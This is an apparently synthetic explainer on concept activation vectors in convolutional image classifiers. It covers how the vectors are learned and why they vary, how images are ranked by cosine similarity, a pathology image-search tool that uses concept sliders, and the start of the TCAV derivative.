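# Concept activation vectors: ranking images by concept, and whether activation maps match concept directions

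## What are activation maps and concept directions, and why assume they match?

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction inside a trained neural network that stands for a concept chosen by a person, such as "striped". Researchers learn it from two groups of example images: a concept set, which shows the concept, and a negative set for contrast. They then use the vector to rank other images by how strongly they show the concept and to map where in a picture the concept registers. They also use it to test whether the network's classifications are sensitive to the concept, a procedure called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. All these uses assume that the numbers inside the network carry the meaning the researcher gave to the vector.

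### From an image to a stack of activation maps

Most studies of CAVs in images use convolutional neural networks, the design that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, before transformers took over. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford course lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives a small example. The image is a grid 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of weights, in this case 5 × 5 × 3, or 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the 75 products plus a constant, and stores the result. It repeats this at every position, moving the filter one pixel at a time. A filter five pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a side of 32, so the results form a 28 × 28 grid, called an activation map or feature map.

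Each of a layer's many filters produces its own map. Six filters, for example, give six maps, which stack into a 28 × 28 × 6 block whose dimensions are height, width and channels, with one channel per filter. The numbers in the block are the layer's activations for that image. To draw a concept map, we treat the block as a grid of 784 positions with a list of six numbers at each, rather than as a stack of six pictures. The next layer's filters run through all six channels at once, so its maps can show combinations of this layer's simpler patterns.

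Channels respond to different things at different depths. Li and colleagues show that filters in the first layer often pick up edges at a particular angle or pairs of opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reproduce examples from earlier networks, including a channel that responds to table lamps and another that responds to bicycle wheels. To label channels systematically, they ran a large collection of annotated images through each network, kept the positions where a channel's activation was in its top 0.5%, and measured how far those positions overlapped with the areas people had marked as "lamp", "grass" and so on. If the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area, they counted the channel as a detector for that concept. This is a low threshold, so a "detector" need not outline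 its object neatly. Still, the results fit the lecture's account, with colours and textures prevailing in the early layers and more detectors for objects and their parts appearing in the last convolutional layer.

Each activation depends only on one region of the image, called its receptive field. For the first layer in the example above, that region is the 5 × 5 patch under the filter. An activation in a second layer of the same kind depends on a 5 × 5 patch of first-layer activations, and so on 9 × 9 pixels. L layers with filters of width K give a receptive field 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels across, if the filters move one step at a time. Real networks also shrink their grids along the way, which makes the field grow much faster. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives widths at the final feature map of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 483 for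 ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3. A typical input image is 224 pixels wide, so in the later networks the field usually covers the whole image.

Some pixels in the field affect the activation more than others, though. Pixels near the centre can influence it along more paths through the network than pixels at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, in many cases, the influence falls away from the centre like a bell curve, so only a fraction of the nominal field has any real effect.

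### What heatmaps leave out

By 2017 the usual way to explain an image classifier's decision was a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each pixel mattered to the result. In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), such a map can show that the pixels of a golf ball mattered, but not whether the classification depended on the ball's round shape or its dimples. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe this limitation as getting the "where" without the "what".

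Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made two further criticisms of heatmaps. The first is that a heatmap explains only one picture, so users who want to understand a whole class have to look through many pictures and judge for themselves. If the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, for example, users still can't tell how much ears matter to the class "cat". The second is that users can't choose which concept the map picks out.

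They also tested how well people read these maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each relied on the picture or the text. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers got the right answer from the heatmaps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test was narrow, with three classes and two kinds of heatmap, and it required a comparison that heatmaps were not designed to make, although people do want explanations for this kind of comparison.

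### A concept as a direction

Kim and colleagues described interpreting a network as a translation problem. A network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in concepts, which would be the axes of a different space. An interpretation is a function from the network's space to the space of concepts, and they proposed looking for a linear function, which is about the simplest kind.

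If a layer outputs m numbers for each image, each image is a point in a space with m axes. If images with stripes tend to lie further in some direction in that space than images without them, that direction can represent "striped". To find it, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of the concept set from those of the negative set, and took the direction at right angles to the boundary. The concept does not have to be one of the network's training classes, and the direction can give weight to hundreds of channels instead of matching a single one.

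The idea is still in use. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) derives a direction for a word such as "Jupiter" by subtracting the average activation for 100 other words from the activation for that word. *ConEx* (2026) uses concept vectors to build heatmaps of an image classifier's decisions.

A direction needs a single list of numbers, but a convolutional layer outputs a block. There are two common ways to turn the block into a list. Kim and colleagues flattened it by stringing all the activations together, which would turn the 28 × 28 × 6 block above into a list of 4,704 numbers. This report calls a CAV learned from such a list a flattened vector. It has a separate weight for every channel at every position. The other way is to pool, which means adding up or averaging each activation map to get one number per channel. Pooling reduces the 4,704 activations to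 six numbers, and a CAV learned from those, called a pooled vector, has six weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) built classifiers on pooled numbers before CAVs existed, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*.

One channel on a 2 × 2 grid illustrates the difference. Suppose a striped patch in the top left corner produces the activations (9, 0, 0, 0), and the same patch in the bottom right produces (0, 0, 0, 9). Flattening makes these points on two different axes, with no indication that they are the same pattern in two places. Pooling by adding turns both into 9 and loses the position. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that the two forms are closely related. If a flattened vector has the same weight for a channel at every position, that weight can come outside the sum, and the result is the same as pooling first and weighting afterwards.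 A pooled vector is therefore a flattened vector whose weight for each channel is the same at every position.

The basic way to compare an image with the CAV is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the products, as a filter does with a patch of pixels. For example, if a layer has two pooled channels and the CAV is (3, 4), image A with activations (6, 8) gets 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Image B with activations (20, 0) gets 3 × 20 + 4 × 0 = 60. By this measure, image B is more striped than image A, even though its second channel has an activation of 0.

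Cosine similarity corrects for size by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The CAV has length 5, image A has length 10 and image B has length 20. A's cosine similarity is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, because its activations point in the same direction as the CAV. B's is 60 / (5 × 20) = 0.6. A value of 0 would mean a right angle, and −1 would mean the opposite direction. A now ranks above B, although B has the larger dot product. An image's concept score is its cosine similarity to a CAV, and Kim and colleagues sorted images by this score.

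### The matching assumption

None of this arithmetic guarantees that a high score means stripes. For that, the activations have to match the meaning given to the vector, both as a whole and, for some uses, position by position. This matching assumption contains four separate claims:

1. The concept corresponds to one direction in the chosen layer.
2. The learned vector points along that direction, and not along something that accompanies the concept.
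3. The vector means the same at every position.
4. An activation at a position describes that part of the image.

There are reasons to find each of these assumptions plausible. The whole approach rests on the working hypothesis that a concept has a direction. In support, Kim and colleagues cited earlier work in which simple linear classifiers had extracted meaningful information from activations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explicitly assume it, and acknowledge that other researchers are studying concepts that are not encoded linearly.

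The name given to a learned vector is the main source of the assumption that the vector points the right way. Researchers call a vector "striped" because they learned it from striped things. Nicolson and colleagues observe that using this name implicitly assumes it describes the vector completely and accurately. If many of the striped examples were also red, the vector might respond to red as well, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement.

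The design of the network gives some support to the assumption that a channel, or any combination of channels, has the same meaning at every position. Each filter slides over the whole image, so when a pattern moves in the image, the activations it produces move with it in the activation map. But a flattened vector has separate weights for the left and right of the image, so it may respond more strongly to stripes on one side. Nicolson and colleagues call this spatial dependence.

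Zhou and colleagues gave the reasoning in 2015 for assuming that activations describe their own part of the image. They expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, and concluded that its activation map shows where that pattern is present. The layout of the grid also suggests this, because the top left activation lines up with the top left of the image once the map is enlarged to the image's size.

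How much of this a researcher has to assume depends on the use. Ranking images requires that the concept has a direction and that the vector follows it. Otherwise, images of something else will fill the top of the list. Whether the vector must also represent the concept the same way at every position depends on the images. Glasses always appear in about the same place in passport photographs, so a vector tuned to that place would rank the photographs well. A striped shirt can appear anywhere in a holiday snapshot, so ranking snapshots does need this consistency. Ranking does not require each activation to describe its own patch of the image, because the score adds up contributions from the whole grid, regardless of which position supplied them.

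A concept map depends on all four claims. To make one, we compute the dot product of the channel activations at each position with the vector's weights, and colour the corresponding part of the image by the result. If the vector encodes grass as well as zebras, the map will highlight grass too. If the weights differ between left and right, two identical shirts on opposite sides of the image will have different shades. And if an activation reflects a much wider area than the square it is drawn over, a zebra may brighten a patch of empty sky next to it.

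## How is a concept activation vector learned?

A researcher who wants a vector for "striped" starts by collecting a concept set. Kim and colleagues ran experiments with 30 images per concept, which they found with a search engine. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tested different set sizes on three networks and recommended at least 60 images.

The negative set is usually the same number of random photographs. A few of them may contain stripes, but this does little harm. The negative set can also be made of images of rival concepts. Kim and colleagues trained a vector for stripes against dotted and meshed textures, and called the result a relative CAV. It captures what separates stripes from other textures, whereas a vector trained against random photographs captures what separates striped images from images in general.

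The researcher then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, which gives a list of m numbers, a, for each image. A linear classifier gives the image a score, w · a + b, where w is a list of m weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until, as far as possible, the concept images score above zero and the negative images score below it. The score is zero everywhere on the boundary between the two sets, so w is at right angles to the boundary, and it points towards the concept images. The CAV is w divided by its length, which gives a vector of length one.

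The code that Kim and colleagues released trains a support vector machine (SVM) by default, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. It also offers logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability that the image shows the concept:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Training then chooses the w and b that make this quantity as large as possible:

(sum of log p(a) over the concept set) + (sum of log(1 − p(a)) over the negative set) − λ‖w‖²

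The first two terms reward high probabilities for concept images and low probabilities for the other images. The last term, called regularisation, penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

There is also a method that needs no training. It averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activations of the concept set) − (mean activations of the negative set)

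For example, if the means are (6, 8) and (3, 4), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). Both methods produce a direction from the negative images towards the concept images, but the two directions can differ by a large angle.

### Many vectors separate the same images

One late layer of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, outputs an 8 × 8 grid with 2,048 channels, which flattens to a list of 131,072 activations. A typical training set might have 50 striped images and 50 random ones, so the linear classifier trained to separate them has over a thousand weights per image.

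Separating the images is easy with this many dimensions. On a flat sheet of paper, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a line. Each extra dimension allows a flat boundary to do this for one more point. In 131,072 dimensions, a flat boundary can therefore split 100 images in any way, even if we assign them to the two sets by tossing a coin. Many different choices of w also give the same split. If we add to w any vector at right angles to all 100 lists of activations, every training image keeps exactly the same score, and at least 130,972 independent directions have this property. Pooling the layer to 2,048 numbers still leaves at least 1,948 such directions.

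Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that the layer represents stripes. Kim and colleagues warned that even a random set of images produces a CAV. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different negative images, and kept only concepts that gave consistent results. Another check is to measure accuracy on images held back from training. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) used one set of random images as the "concept" and other random sets as negatives. Tests on held-back images confirmed that these classifiers had learned nothing meaningful.

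Many vectors fit the images equally well, and in logistic regression the penalty determines which one training produces. Without the penalty, the weights for separable images would grow forever, because lengthening w always pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The penalty also removes any part of w that is at right angles to all the training activations, since that part adds length without improving the fit. The default SVM code uses stochastic gradient descent, which processes the images in random order and stops after a limited number of passes, so the resulting vector depends partly on chance. Martin trained SVMs on identical images, changing only the random seed, and got surprisingly different vectors.

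Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much the vectors vary in the 131,072-dimensional layer. They kept the 60 concept images fixed and trained SVMs against 30 different sets of random photographs. The classifiers averaged 95% accuracy on new images, but two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. This is still far above chance, because two random directions in so many dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.01 of zero. The vectors share a component, and most of the rest depends on the optimiser and on which negative images were used.

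Martin had already examined how this instability affects TCAV. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for that class. A score near 0.5 means the concept doesn't consistently raise or lower that output. Martin computed the score for the concept "stripes" and the class "zebra" 100 times per method, using ten negative sets and ten ways of choosing the training images. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation in brackets, for a middle layer (mixed6) and the 131,072-dimensional layer (mixed9).

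| Method | mixed6 | mixed9 |
|---|---|---|
| One SVM | 0.83 (0.054) | 0.48 (0.284) |
| Average of 100 SVMs | 0.85 (0.021) | 0.45 (0.166) |
| Difference of means | 0.87 (0.012) | 0.56 (0.085) |
| Difference of means, 500 negative images instead of 50 | 0.87 (0.010) | 0.56 (0.042) |

With a single SVM in the later layer, one run could easily give a score of 0.2 and the next 0.75, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether stripes matter to the model's zebra prediction. Averaging 100 SVMs removes the effect of the random seed, but most of the spread in scores remains. Taking the difference of means reduces the spread much more.

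The difference of means was also robust to changes in the concept set. Martin removed 30 of the 34 striped training images at random and repeated this 50 times. In one late layer, the new vectors all had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 or more with the original. For grassland, a more varied concept, the lowest value was about 0.6. Adding random photographs to the concept set also had little effect on the direction. The added photographs move the set's mean straight towards the negative mean, which shortens the difference without turning it.

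### Detecting a concept and adding it

A vector can be stable and still point the wrong way, so it matters which direction each method is aiming for. Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel 1 responds to stripes and also to brightness, and channel 2 responds to brightness alone. Brightness here is a distractor, meaning anything that changes the activations without being part of the concept. Take three images without stripes, with brightness 1, 3 and 5, and the same three images with stripes added:

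- without stripes: (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5)
- with stripes: (2, 1), (4, 3), (6, 5)

The best detector is the vector (1, −1). It subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, which cancels the brightness and leaves 0 for every plain image and 1 for every striped one. But adding stripes to an image raises channel 1 by one and leaves channel 2 unchanged, so the activations move along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the detector. The difference of means, (4, 3) − (3, 3) = (1, 0), gives this direction.

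The vector (1, 0) is a poor detector of stripes. It gives the plain images scores of 1, 3 and 5 and the striped ones 2, 4 and 6, so a bright plain image outranks two striped ones, and only six of the nine possible striped-plain pairs are in the right order. Moving along (1, −1) is a poor way to add stripes, because it also lowers channel 2, as if the picture had got darker.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from brain imaging research to CAVs, calling the classifier's weights a filter and the concept's own direction a pattern. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, so it gives weight to any channel that helps, including channels that only cancel noise. To get a pattern vector, we predict the activations from the label, one channel at a time. This measures how much each channel changes, on average, when the concept is present.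 With two labels, concept and no concept, the pattern vector is exactly the difference between the mean activations of the two groups.

The angle between the classifier's weights and the concept direction depends on the noise. Pahde and colleagues derive the weights that keep the response to the concept fixed while making the score vary as little as possible within each set. With almost no noise besides the distractor, these weights are (1, −1), as above. If each channel also has its own random noise, as large as the distractor, they become (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the concept. Subtracting channel 2 now adds that channel's own noise to the score as well as reducing the distractor's effect, so the score varies least when less of channel 2 is subtracted.

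The scale of the channels also affects the learned vector. If we multiply one channel's activations by 1,000, the concept's effect on that channel grows 1,000 times, and so does the channel's entry in the pattern vector. Unpenalised logistic regression instead divides the channel's weight by 1,000, which keeps the scores the same. Putting all channels on a common scale before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that researchers often skip this step.

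A pattern vector can still include a distractor if the distractor's average differs between the two sets of images. In the example, both sets had the same average brightness. If the striped images had brightness 2, 4 and 6 instead, their mean would be (5, 4), and the difference of means would be (2, 1), which contains brightness as well as stripes. Pahde and colleagues' argument that pattern vectors ignore distractors assumes that the distractors are unrelated to the concept label.

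To test the two kinds of vector against a known concept direction, they edited images. They stamped a date onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the beaks or wings of computer-generated birds. Each edit gave a pair of images that differed only in the concept, and they used the change in activations between the two as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and for all three datasets, pattern vectors were closer to this direction than SVM vectors were, although the SVMs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Two other networks and three other classifiers showed the same trends.

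The result matches what the two-channel example predicts, but the test suits pattern vectors because it defines the true direction as the change that adding the concept makes. A more independent comparison is how well each vector works in use, such as in removing a shortcut from a network. Pahde and colleagues had stamped dates on 1% of the melanoma images and on no other images, to encourage the network to treat the date as a sign of melanoma. They then retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV for dates, and tested it on images that all had the stamp. VGG16 was 28% accurate before the correction. The best of four classifier vectors raised this to 37%, and the pattern vector raised it to 69%. In ResNet18, the pattern vector also did best on the stamped images (73%, against 60% for the best classifier vector), but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%.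 With the brightened X-rays, logistic regression beat the pattern vector in ResNet18, 74% to 67%.

They also checked TCAV scores on ten classes of birds, designed so that a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each class and everything else was random. A network that recognises these birds has to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should be as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern vectors gave this result in all three networks, but classifier vectors gave it only in ResNet18.

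Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend pattern vectors for applications that move activations along the concept direction or estimate the effect of moving them, such as shortcut removal and TCAV. They suggest that classifier vectors may be better for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Ranking is closer to this task, because a good ranking puts images with the concept above images without it. Their measure of separation is also a ranking measure, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

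They scored images with the dot product, whereas an image's concept score is a cosine similarity. In the two-channel example, dividing by each image's length cancels the brightness, and both vectors then rank all the striped images above all the plain ones. An advantage in dot products therefore need not carry over to concept scores, although distractors don't generally cancel so completely.

### FastCAV and the cost of training

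The classifier's advantage also depends on having enough images to learn what to cancel. *FastCAV* provides the largest comparison on this point. Its method subtracts the mean of all the images, concept and negative together, from the mean of the concept images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the result is always a scaled version of the difference of means, so the two vectors are identical once both are scaled to length one. When the concept and negative sets are the same size, the result is half the difference of means.

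Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the method on eight networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones each time. On average, it was 46 times faster than training an SVM, and it was up to 64 times faster in some cases. In the 131,072-dimensional layer of Inception v3, one vector took 0.3 seconds instead of 17. In a transformer layer with about a million activations, it took 6 seconds instead of about 250. The difference matters when a study needs hundreds of vectors for each concept. For one network, training the SVMs for all the layers was still unfinished after four days.

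FastCAV was faster than the SVM without losing much accuracy. Averaged over layers, it classified new images correctly 95% of the time in Inception v3, compared with 93% for the SVM. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the SVM was more accurate, with 93% compared with FastCAV's 90%. Across all the vectors computed, FastCAV was more accurate in 43.6% of cases, the SVM in 36.9%, and the rest were ties. FastCAV was also more stable. In the Inception layer where SVM vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with each other, FastCAV vectors averaged 0.80.

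These results look hard to square with the two-channel example, where the difference of means was a poor detector. A formula from classical statistics helps to reconcile them. If the activations of both sets form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, the direction that separates them best is

Σ⁻¹ (mean of the concept set − mean of the negative set)

where Σ is a table, called a covariance matrix, of how much each pair of channels varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, turns the difference of means away from the noisy directions. In the example, this is what turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). If the noise is equally strong in every direction, Σ⁻¹ has no effect on the direction, and the difference of means is already the best detector.

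Real activations don't meet this condition, but correcting for their noise means estimating Σ, and 120 images provide very little information about how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the full formula in Inception v3, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 95% for the plain difference of means. But in one transformer, ViT-B/16, it did best of all the methods, with 89% against 83%. Regularisation offers a compromise between the classifier vector and the difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues show that for ridge regression, another linear classifier, a strong enough penalty turns the first into the second, so increasing λ moves the vector gradually towards the difference of means.

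Skipping the correction sometimes makes the vector much less accurate. For one concept in a late layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM was 95% accurate and FastCAV only 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues think that in such cases the two means are close together compared with the spread of the images, as in the two-channel example. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these cases.

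So the difference of means is the natural choice for moving activations. For ranking, a classifier should in principle work better, but the advantage may not appear with a few dozen images, so it makes sense to try both on images held back from training.

### What the negative images contribute

One way to reduce instability is to use more random images, which are easy to collect. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the concept images fixed, drew N random images, and measured the total variance of the resulting vector's weights. For penalised logistic regression, they proved that this total falls in proportion to 1/N when N is large, so using ten times as many random images cuts the variance to about a tenth. They proved similar results for SVMs and the difference of means. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the variance followed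 the same curve in networks for images, text and tabular data, and in networks that combine images with text.

The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often fell at first and then levelled off, even as the vector kept becoming more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to the fact that the score depends only on whether each image's sensitivity is positive or negative. If some zebra pictures have a sensitivity of almost exactly zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip their sign. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. They advise using the difference of means with as many negative images as possible for a stable vector, and several runs with fewer images each for a stable TCAV score.

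More negative images can't remove all the uncertainty, however. Schnoor and colleagues give the full covariance of the difference of means:

Σ_c / n_c + Σ_n / n_n

Here Σ_c and Σ_n are the covariance matrices of the concept and negative images, and n_c and n_n are the numbers of images. Wenkmann and Garreau's result concerns the second term, because they treated the concept images as fixed. The first term measures how much it would matter if a researcher had found a different 50 pictures of stripes. If each kind of image has a total variance of 1, then 50 of each gives 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Using 500 negative images lowers this to 0.022, but it can't fall below 0.02 without more concept images.

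A stable vector may still not point in the concept's direction. Wenkmann and Garreau's proof assumes that the vector approaches some limit as N grows, but does not establish whether that limit is the concept's direction. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues show that the expected vector is the average activation for the concept minus the average activation for the kind of image used as negatives. Any change in the negatives' average therefore shifts the expected vector by the same amount.

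Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to close-ups of flat textures. The striped images are all close-ups, with average activations of (1, 1). If the negative set is random photographs, which average (0, 0), the difference of means is (1, 1), which weights stripes and close-ups equally. If the negative set is dotted textures, which average (0, 1), the difference is (1, 0), which is stripes alone. Both vectors would be named "striped" even though they are 45 degrees apart, and collecting more images of the same kinds would make the estimate of that angle more precise without reducing it.

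The better choice of negatives isn't always obvious. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained vectors for medical findings in chest X-rays, using radiologists' reports to sort the images. Accuracy was lower when the negatives were X-rays whose reports ruled out the finding than when they were random X-rays, for FastCAV and for two kinds of classifier. They had expected the opposite, and they suspect a problem with how they sampled the report-based negatives.

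Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negative images "rather arbitrary" and criticise earlier work for largely overlooking it. To show what could go wrong, they manipulated a CAV in a small image classifier so that the sensitivities of three classes moved towards whichever signs they chose, which pushes a TCAV score towards 0 or 1. They present this deliberate attack as a worst case, and leave to future work the question of how far the vector moves between two negative sets that a careful researcher might choose.

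## How are images ranked with the vector, and what does the ranking leave out?

We rank images by concept score, the cosine similarity between each image's activations and the CAV. Kim and colleagues did this for one class at a time, with images they had not used to train the vector, and looked at the three images at each end of the list. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes, and when they sorted pictures of neckties with a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing ties.

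Kim and colleagues used these lists to check that a vector captures its concept. A vector for "striped" that ranks plain images highest, for example, has failed. They also used the lists to expose biases in the concept set. They suggest that the pinstripes relate to the suits and ties a CEO may wear. If so, the "CEO" vector partly represents business clothing, because many of the example photographs showed it.

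Martin warns that sorting is open to confirmation bias, because whether a list looks like a success or a bias depends on what the viewer expected the concept to include. His sorting experiments used a late layer of Inception v3. In one, he sorted 500 pictures of grassland with a "grassland" vector to find the most typical examples, which he suggests as a way for an analyst to get to know a large concept set. In another, he sorted pictures of zebras with a vector for "banded", learned from textures whose stripes looked quite different from a zebra's. He thought this worked remarkably well, but he based that judgment on three images from each end of the list.

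### Dot products, cosines and distances

The order of the list depends on how we compare the activations with the vector. Suppose a layer has two pooled channels and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. Three images give these results:

| Image | Activations | Length | Dot product with the CAV | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 0) | 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| b | (8, 6) | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
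| c | (2, 10) | 10.2 | 7.6 | 0.75 |

Ranking the images by dot product gives the order b, c, a, while ranking by cosine gives b, a, c. The dot product depends on how much activation lies along the CAV, and c has more than twice as much as a. The cosine depends only on how closely the activation's direction matches the CAV, regardless of the activation's strength. Image a is 37 degrees from the CAV and c is 42 degrees from it, so a ranks above c by cosine.

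The dot product can favour images that activate the layer strongly for any reason, while the cosine favours images that contain little besides the concept. Suppose the layer has a third channel, which responds to crowds and has a weight of zero in the CAV. If image b also contains a crowd, with an activation of 10, its dot product is still 10, but its cosine falls to 10 / √200 = 0.71 and it drops from first place to last. A zebra in a busy scene can therefore rank below a plain piece of cloth with fainter stripes. The cosine also doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activations, so an image with activations (0.08, 0.06) gets the highest possible score.

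Martin also mentions sorting images by their distance from the concept set's mean activations, which favors typical images. If the mean is (8, 6), an image with activations (16, 12) has twice as much of the concept in the same proportions, but it ranks last because it is 10 units from the mean, while a and c are both only 7.2 units away.

### Steering a medical image search

Pathologists who are unsure about a biopsy sometimes look for similar images from past patients. A search tool can find these, but it may match the wrong features, such as inflammation when the pathologist cares about the shape of the glands. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, used CAVs to give pathologists some control over which features are matched. Their tool, SMILY, uses a trained network to turn each image into 128 numbers,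 then returns the images whose numbers are closest to those of the query. They added sliders for concepts such as "fused glands", a feature that helps to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

Two pathologists marked which of 100 images showed each concept, and a linear classifier trained on these labels produced the CAV for each slider. Setting a slider to 0.5 adds half of its CAV to the query's numbers, and the tool then finds the images closest to this new point.

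This ranks images by two criteria at once. If q is the query, v is a CAV of length one, s is the slider setting and x is another image, the squared straight-line distance from x to the new point is

‖x − (q + s v)‖² = ‖x − q‖² − 2s (x − q) · v + s²

The first term is the squared distance from the original query. The second reduces the distance for images with more of the concept than the query, as measured by the dot product. The last is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the order. With a small s, the search returns similar images with a little more of the concept. As s grows, the order approaches a ranking by dot product alone.

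Cai and colleagues tested the sliders on 40 query images, ten for each of four concepts. Two pathologists rated how strongly the results showed the concept, without knowing which results came from the adjusted search. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the adjusted results showed more of the concept in 99% of cases. Another tool, which searched for images like examples the user picked, did so in 82% of cases. About 20 labelled images were enough to learn a vector with a cosine similarity of around 0.9 to the one learned from all the labels. SMILY's vectors are much more stable than those in Inception v3's late layer, and a likely reason is that they have 128 weights instead of 131,072.

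The tests also found some unintended matches. Another pathologist, who wasn't told the concepts' names, identified most of them correctly from the results, but for "fused glands" also guessed three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. At its highest setting, the slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue, which contains small dots that look like heavily fused glands.

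Users expected images with less of "fused glands" to show separate glands, but some showed no glands at all. In any concept ranking, a low score means that an image lacks whatever distinguishes the concept set from the negative set. The image doesn't necessarily show the opposite concept. Cai and colleagues fixed the problem by using images of the opposite concept as negatives.

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY and a conventional search tool on prostate images that had previously received conflicting diagnoses. They rated SMILY's results as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7), and all twelve preferred it. Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, although the study was too small to detect a subtle change. SMILY also let users crop the query and search by example, so the preference can't be attributed to the concept sliders alone.

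### Why the top images can mislead

Suppose 100 photographs in a collection of 1,000 contain stripes. If a vector ranks ten of them first and the other 90 at random, the top ten will all contain stripes, just as they would in a perfect ranking. Anyone who looks only at those ten will overestimate how well the ranking works.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found this problem in single channels. They measured how well each channel's strongest activations overlapped with the areas people had marked as a concept, such as a dog or an aeroplane. The images with the strongest activations looked convincing, but many other images of the same concept had zero overlap. They proposed showing one example from each tenth of the non-zero scores instead. The areas highlighted by single channels made little sense below the higher tenths, but with weighted combinations of channels, most of the examples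 for "dog" and "aeroplane" were sensible even near the bottom. The same sampling would show where a concept ranking becomes unreliable.

The top images can also mislead even when they all contain the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared two vectors for "car" in a late layer of ResNet50. They trained one as an ordinary classifier on images with and without cars, and the other to match outlines that people had drawn around the cars. They then sorted 100 new images by cosine similarity to each vector. The classifier vector's top images were street scenes, with roads, buildings and plants as well as cars, while the other vector's were close-ups of shiny car parts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues say the cars differ in size because the score is a sum over all positions, so metal that fills the picture adds to it everywhere.

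Either of these lists could look like a success on its own. All 100 images contained cars, so the top-ranked ones were bound to show cars. We can't tell from the street scenes whether the car or the road raised the score. To find out, we would also have to rank images of empty roads and of cars away from roads. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that top images give an overview of what a vector represents but are less effective at revealing spurious cues, which are features that predict a concept without being part of it. Concept maps revealed these cues more reliably, as did artificial images designed to match the vector.

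### Presence and use

Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the network uses the concept. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for a prediction. Ranking can only help answer whether the concept is encoded, because it doesn't involve the layers after the CAV's layer, which turn activations into a classification.

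To study use, we split the network in two at that layer. The first part turns an image into activations a. The second turns those activations into a score for each class, and we write h(a) for the score of the class we are interested in, such as "zebra". If we move the activations a small distance ε along the CAV v, the score changes from h(a) to h(a + εv). Dividing the change by ε, and letting ε shrink towards zero, gives the directional derivative:

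S = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

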